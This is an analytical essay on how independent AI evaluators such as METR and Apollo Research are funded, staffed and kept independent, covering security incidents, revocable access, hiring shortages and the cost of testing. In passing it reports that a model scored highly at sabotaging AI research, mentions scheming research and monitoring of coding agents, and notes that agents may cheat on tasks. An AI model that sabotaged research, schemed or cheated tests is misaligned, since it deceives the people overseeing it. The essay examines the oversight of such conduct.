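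The researcher had no access to sensitive material, and the key worked only for public models. The second incident came closer to being serious. In early May, METR learned that attackers, apparently after money, were probing its systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. It should have held only results from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some output from sensitive ones.

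An independent security researcher found the fault and told METR, which took the database offline and paid a reward. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or taken anything private. When METR was first warned of the attack, it had shut down nearly all of its public services, including this one, but it put the service back up a few days later without spotting the fault.

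Both incidents look like mistakes METR made because it had grown faster than its security. A large developer would have had a security department long before. METR has since hired a security lead, paid for more outside help and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It was also planning to hire a full-time security engineer.

Because of these incidents, Anthropic has a better argument for withholding its architecture than commercial secrecy alone. If METR lost control of details that help a competitor or a hostile government build more capable models, the evaluation could do more harm than good. But METR's evaluators at Anthropic use Anthropic's computers, so less of the most sensitive material should need to pass through METR's systems. This arrangement is safer, but it also makes it easier for Anthropic to cut off the evaluators' access.

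METR deserves some credit for publishing an account that made it look careless. But before publication it showed the account to several of the AI companies it works with, and made minor wording changes in response. That was sensible because the post was about those companies' data, but it also shows how routinely METR has to consider developers' reactions, even when writing about itself.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

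Gyges's point about revocable access is the hardest to answer, because METR's rules can't stop developers from revoking it. The effect can be large even if a developer never makes a threat. Suppose METR believes that a harsh report has a 20% chance of ending its access, and that continued access would lead to five more reports. Publishing the harsh report would then mean one fewer future report on average. An honest evaluator might reasonably leave out a minor criticism that seemed less valuable than a future report, and readers would not know it had been left out.

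Something like this already happened when the investigators of the Hugging Face attack made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in. Their concern was about developers in general, so even an evaluator who never expected to work with OpenAI again would have shared it.

Anthropic would also be harmed by ending METR's access. Amodei has publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators, and removing METR after a critical report would attract more attention than the report itself. METR would survive because it works with other developers and doesn't need Anthropic's money. It therefore has some bargaining power, mostly while embedded evaluation is new and journalists are watching.

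More evaluators could weaken that position. If Anthropic also had embedded evaluators from Accenture and Hugging Face, it could let its agreement with METR lapse and still say that it had embedded evaluators. Competition between evaluators is good for capacity, but it also lets a developer favour the ones that cause it the least trouble.

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI, announced in November, shows the same weakness more clearly, because its team of six will be there for only four months. The team's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is valuable, since readers can't judge a reassuring report without knowing what the team couldn't see. But Apollo argued in a post on 1 October that checking a developer's case about scheming takes persistent, deep access, and four months is hardly persistent, though it might cover part of one model's development.

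During the pilot, Apollo may also want OpenAI to renew the arrangement and perhaps to buy its monitoring product. It is too early to judge the pilot by its findings. When they appear, it will matter whether Apollo chose its own questions, whether it could interview staff privately, and how much OpenAI removed from the report.

### What would settle the dispute

A legal right of access would answer much of Gyges's third charge. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American legislation on frontier AI should include embedded evaluators, along with duties to assess risks and to test and audit models. If Congress passed such a law, a developer could no longer end an evaluation because it disliked the results. But if the law let developers freely choose and replace their evaluators, most of the present problem would remain.

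A public body or a pooled fund could choose and pay the evaluators. This would also let companies like Accenture serve as evaluators without depending on the developer they assess. Until then, a multi-year contract that the developer can't end early because of a critical report would be a useful substitute, and Anthropic could offer one without waiting for Congress.

The right to publish still needs to be tested. Reuters reported that the day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions. METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic isn't a full test of the new terms. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the work began earlier and was separate from the embedded team. NDTV reported that Anthropic's redactions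 limited how precisely METR could present its estimates. If the embedded team's first report is as heavily redacted, the categories Anthropic described as "narrow" will not be narrow in practice.

Developers could test how well a small outside team finds problems by planting some. A few trusted people at Anthropic could hide ten realistic problems in its records, such as a skipped safety test or a misclassified incident, and count how many METR's team found in three months. Outsiders would learn more from the result than from any argument about whether six people are enough. The result would also show which kinds of problem the team tends to miss.

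Critics would be most swayed by a case in which an outsider's finding stopped or delayed a release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists two recent cases in which the release went ahead. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Anthropic released the model that month. Apollo also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores that beat the human baselines, and OpenAI released it too.

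Neither release was necessarily a mistake. A model can be capable of sabotage without being inclined to it, and METR later agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Apollo's willingness to withhold its approval is some evidence of independent judgement, but the cases also show that a developer could release a model without that approval.

The absence of a stopped release is weaker evidence that evaluators lack influence if few models deserve to be stopped. METR has reported on twelve models or groups of models in partnership with their developers. If each had a 5% chance of a fault serious enough to delay it, and METR would always have found the fault and persuaded the developer to act, there would still be a 54% chance of no delays at all (0.95¹²). If the chance of a fault were 20%, the probability of no delays would be only about 7%, so their absence would be much more suspicious.

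Developers may also fix a problem quietly after an evaluator raises it, leaving no public sign that an outsider changed the release. Evaluators could make this visible by recording each serious recommendation and its date, then publishing the list with the developer's responses once it is safe. METR did something close to this for gpt-oss in 2025.

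## Whether more money brings more output

Six people may be too few to examine a frontier developer, but more money does not always bring more staff. METR has had the money to hire more people since the summer of 2026, though its chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it can't find enough. Apart Research, a small group that trains newcomers and does its own research, had warned a year earlier that it might close for lack of money. Apollo argued in January 2026 that a nonprofit could not grow fast enough to meet demand.

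All three could be right about their own organisations. Donors need to know what limits each group's output, because a large grant to one that can't hire may mostly raise salaries or go unspent.

### METR's shortage of researchers

Barnes told Business Insider that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. METR researcher Neev Parikh said the shortage of people already limited which questions the group could study. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help.

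Low salaries are not the obvious cause. METR's job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with more for exceptional candidates, and other METR advertisements have gone up to $503,000. Some software engineers at Meta had base salaries of $450,000, according to iefimerida's *Μισθοί που ζαλίζουν*, which cites an analysis of visa applications. METR's president, Chris Painter, said its pay was close to the companies' but did not include stock. Stock matters a lot when a developer is about to go public, because an employee's shares could be worth more than several years' salary.

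METR's own requirements also limit whom it can hire. It wants technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, and it usually gives candidates an in-person trial as well as work tests. For its research on whether models would choose to cause harm, it planned to hire a team leader first and other researchers later. One unfilled senior post can therefore delay several junior hires, even when there is money for their salaries.

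Higher pay would presumably still attract some people, but the cost of each extra person could rise quickly. Suppose METR's 35 employees cost $600,000 each a year, including computing and office space, and METR has to raise everyone's pay by $50,000 to attract five more. The new employees would cost $3.25 million a year and the raises for existing staff $1.75 million, so each extra person would cost $1 million. If the necessary raise were $150,000, each would cost $1.8 million.

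At the same illustrative $600,000 per person-year, METR's $71 million in commitments would pay for about 118 person-years, or just over three years of a staff of 35.

| Staff | Cost per year at $600,000 each | How long $71 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | $21 million | 3.4 years |
| 70 | $42 million | 1.7 years |
| 175 | $105 million | 8 months |

Barnes's claim is therefore plausible at METR's present size. If she found enough people to make the team five times as large, METR would soon be short of money again unless donors gave much more.

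The change from one limit to the other was also recent. In its autumn 2025 progress report, METR was still asking donors for money and said each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The $71 million is nearly five times that combined request of about $15 million, although it may have to last several years.

### Groups that were short of money

In 2025 Apart Research sought $954,800 to keep eight full-time staff for a year. It warned that without enough money it would have to disband a team it had spent two and a half years building. The request, which included research software, travel and its fiscal sponsor's fee, came to about $119,000 per person, a fifth of the figure assumed for METR. One fund had rated Apart's application highly but was short of money. Apart also blamed slow replies from donors for the late appeal.

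Apart survived, and in 2026 Founders Pledge paid for a team at Apart to build manipulation evaluations. Apart's crisis doesn't prove that donors made a mistake, because they may have thought other groups would use the money better. But Apart already had its staff, so a donor who valued their work could have kept it going without recruiting anyone.

Funding groups like Apart can also reduce the shortage of people later. Apart's hackathons and research programmes give people a first experience of AI safety work, and it says participants have found jobs at organisations including METR and Anthropic. If donors fund only organisations that hire experienced researchers, those organisations will compete for the same people while nobody funds the training of more. FAR.AI's plan to train more than twenty fellows a year should help, though a new fellow is unlikely to lead an investigation inside a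 developer for some time.

Apollo's position in December 2024 was closer to Apart's than to METR's. Apollo Research said that fundraising had "meaningfully detracted" from the time its leaders spent on technical work and management. It wanted money to hire more people and to pay "less uncompetitive salaries". Yet all five jobs it had filled in the previous six months had gone to its first-choice candidates. This suggests that Apollo could have hired more staff with more money, at least for the next few posts. It is weaker evidence about whether Apollo could have found fifty people of the same quality.

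An organisation's finances can also change within months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety nonprofit, held its first fundraiser in six years in December 2025 and raised $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. It then received two more large gifts, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). One of them was $10 million, almost four times the shortfall. A group that doesn't know whether such a gift is coming can't safely offer someone a permanent job, so the same sum promised in advance is probably worth more to it. FAR.AI said one benefit of its own funding commitments was that they would let it attract researchers with "competitive, long-term positions".

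### Apollo's case for becoming a company

Besides growing demand, Apollo Research gave two reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation. It thought safety research and tools were far behind what was needed and that catching up would take a much larger organisation. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

Apollo raised a seed round, an early sale of shares in a young company, to build its product. The investors included 50Y, Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said investors had offered more than it was seeking, but did not announce the amount.

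A nonprofit can charge for its services, as FAR.AI does, but it can't sell shares, so it has to pay for a new product from donations, loans or past income. A company can also give its staff shares, which might partly close the gap Painter described, although shares in a start-up are much riskier than shares in Anthropic.

Nonprofit status can help an organisation recruit from abroad. METR says it can probably sponsor foreign researchers for a US work visa outside the annual limit, an exemption that covers nonprofit research organisations but not ordinary companies. Apollo can instead transfer some of its staff from London to San Francisco.

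Apollo's general claim about nonprofits looks weaker than it did in January. METR and FAR.AI, both charities, have together raised commitments of around $100 million since the start of 2025. A lack of investors isn't stopping them from building much larger research teams, though neither has yet shown that it can use the money to do so.

The case is stronger for software. Donors have little reason to pay for security tools for companies that can afford them. One monitoring product can also serve many customers without a matching increase in researchers, whereas each evaluation takes skilled people. This is an advantage if skilled people are the scarcest resource.

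In May, Apollo Research described its product, Watcher, as having two parts. One monitors coding agents as they work and blocks undesirable actions or steers the agents back to their task. The other lets a company examine its current and past use of agents to find out what went wrong. The Watcher team also researches monitoring and intends to publish this research so that developers can improve their own systems.

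Watcher could draw effort away from public research. Paying customers' problems are usually more urgent than papers. The researchers who know most about catching misbehaving agents are also the most useful to Watcher, and a detection method may earn more if competitors can't read about it. Keeping the product team separate helps protect research from urgent customer requests, but it does less to reduce the demand for those researchers or the incentive to keep methods secret.

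So far there is little sign that this has happened. Apollo said in May that evaluations had become its second priority, behind basic research on how scheming arises, because tests of today's models can't reveal what the next generation will do. In two days at the end of September and the start of October, Apollo published principles for embedded evaluations, an account of its chief executive's testimony to the US Senate, and an argument about the access evaluators need. These contribute to policy, but new experiments would be better evidence that Apollo is keeping up its research.

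Watcher could improve Apollo's research by showing how agents fail in ordinary use, which artificial tests can't. Apollo could make the balance between research and product easier to judge by publishing each year how many people work on each. Keeping that balance will be harder if Watcher succeeds and needs more engineers, or if it struggles and Apollo's investors want it to take priority.

### What growth has brought so far

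METR's output can be compared before and after it received most of its new money, using its progress reports and its list of updates. The count again leaves out short notes and routine measurements of a model's time horizon.

| Period | Main public outputs | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2025 | 4: a review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the gpt-oss review and the MALT dataset | 1.3 |
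| March–June 2026 | 7, including the Frontier Risk Report | 1.8 |
| July–early November 2026 | 5 or 6: the Hugging Face investigation, an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring, plus the study of Anthropic's research pace if counted separately | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The number of outputs has not clearly risen, but their scale has. In autumn 2025, METR's main risk assessments each covered a single model or report. By the following spring, it was examining four companies at once. Greater access, which METR could not have bought with donations, explains part of this change.

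The timing makes this comparison a weak test of whether the money increased output. METR raised the $71 million in the six months to mid-August, so very little of it can have paid for work in the first two periods. People who joined in the summer would barely have settled in by November. A fair test probably won't be possible until late 2027.

Staff numbers give an earlier indication, and they fit Barnes's account. METR seems to have had few more employees in November than in July, when she gave the interview. Earlier in the year, it had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. It had also given full-time jobs to some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, which raised headcount but may have added little capacity because they already worked for METR.

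Some of the new money will also go on security, which never appears as output. After attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models, METR widened its monitoring and introduced a formal security review for researchers who want to put an application online. These changes were sensible, but they take staff time, and a larger organisation with access to more developers' secrets will need more such measures.

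FAR.AI has even less of a record since its 2025 funding commitments. Before them, it published about a dozen papers a year. If it doubles its research staff and the new researchers are as productive as the old ones, it might publish about 24 a year. Its plan runs until about January 2027, and papers take time to write, so a low count for 2026 would be weak evidence that the money had failed to raise output.

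In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI set a goal of three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. Donors can't use this goal as a test unless FAR.AI says in advance what would count as a breakthrough. Its aim of getting developers to adopt safety standards is easier to check.

### Longer tasks and the cost of testing

METR may need more money to learn as much as it used to, even with the same staff. As models improve, tests have to include longer tasks, and AI agents use more computing power the longer they work.

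The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a METR experiment in which six models tried to shorten the training time of a small language model, in a contest that volunteers had been working on since 2024. Each attempt could cost up to $10,000 for computing and running the agent. METR wanted to find each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which a human, rather than the AI, achieves more improvement for the same money.

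METR estimated that people had needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two models at first seemed to have made progress, but careful checking showed that their gains were random noise. Long tests also require this checking, which takes up the time of researchers METR is short of.

If METR built twenty new long tasks and gave each model eight attempts at each, as in its original time-horizon study, testing one model would cost $1.6 million at $10,000 an attempt. Testing five models would cost $8 million, about as much as METR spent on everything in 2024. Timing people on twenty 200-hour tasks would take 12,000 hours of human work and add $1.8 million at $150 an hour, although METR could reuse those times for later models.

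These figures are illustrative, and developers' free tokens would cover some of the cost. METR could also make two attempts at each task instead of eight, which would cut the cost per model to $400,000. The uncertainty from differences between attempts would double, but the uncertainty from having only twenty tasks would stay the same.

METR can use more money productively without hiring many new researchers, because it can pay contractors by the hour and buy computing power. It still needs skilled people to design the tasks and to notice when an agent has cheated. METR was already building longer tasks in autumn 2025, but its measurements still became unreliable for the best models in spring 2026.

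### Hiring from developers

METR has recently hired several people from frontier developers. Tom Cunningham, a senior economist, came from OpenAI in 2025. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, intending to join METR. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026).

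Whether such hires increase the total number of safety researchers depends on who, if anyone, replaces them. If METR hires ten safety researchers from developers, and the developers replace six of them with people who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, the total rises by six. If the developers replace nobody, the total doesn't change. It also doesn't change if they recruit the replacements from FAR.AI or Redwood, because the shortage then moves to those organisations.

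The same person may still be more useful outside a frontier developer. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that governments won't have the will to restrain AI while the public can't see what the companies are doing. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible. However good his research was, he couldn't have judged Anthropic as an outsider while he worked there.

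The argument is less clear for Engels, who plans to study where misalignment comes from in training and whether current remedies are enough. A developer's safety team could do much of that work and would have easier access to the training. At METR, he should have more freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

People disagree about how much METR has drawn on researchers already in the field. Only a few of its staff held full-time technical safety jobs immediately before METR hired them, but a broader count includes the roughly half who had been active in AI safety for years and would probably have found related work elsewhere. Developers have hired experienced safety researchers in far greater numbers than METR has, so METR's recent hires offset only a small part of the movement of researchers to developers.

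Benton's and Engels's moves also suggest that pay is not the only way to ease the shortage. Both said they moved mainly because of the danger they saw in AI, and both left their jobs within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Two people are not much evidence, but public alarm may have made it easier for METR to recruit since Barnes described the problem.

### New demand for auditors

Developers and governments may soon want far more of this work than the small groups can supply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed the White House accord on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord is voluntary, with no legal penalty for ignoring it. Illinois's audit requirement, due to start in 2028, should create more reliable demand. California's auditor registry could help developers find auditors, but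 a listing would not show that an auditor can assess a frontier model. In August, 金融界 reported that a bill under discussion in Washington would require outside safety audits of large developers.

The number of people this would take depends mainly on what counts as an audit. If each of the accord's six companies had a permanent team of six, like METR's at Anthropic, that would take 36 people, about as many as METR employs. If each company instead had one assessment a year the size of METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, which took about half a year of one person's work, three people could do them all. A loosely worded rule would therefore be easy to satisfy, and the audits might reveal little.

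Painter thinks the field could grow very quickly once the industry agrees on norms or governments set clear rules. He also thinks clear rules might persuade more employees of AI companies to join METR. This is plausible, since a role set in law would be more secure and influential than an arrangement a developer can end. But the same rules would also create well-paid jobs for the same people at consultancies such as Accenture.

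Rules on who may pay an auditor would affect the small groups differently. If the audited company has to pay, as in financial auditing, METR couldn't take the fee without giving up its policy on developers' money. FAR.AI could take some of the work before reaching its 10% cap. Apollo has no such cap, but a strict rule on conflicts of interest might stop it from auditing companies that buy Watcher. If a public fund paid instead, all three could compete, and METR could keep its policy.

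An auditor who will lead work inside a developer in 2028 needs experience before then, whether or not the rules require it. METR, FAR.AI and Apollo could provide some of it by hiring more junior staff in 2027, although training them would leave experienced researchers less time for evaluations.
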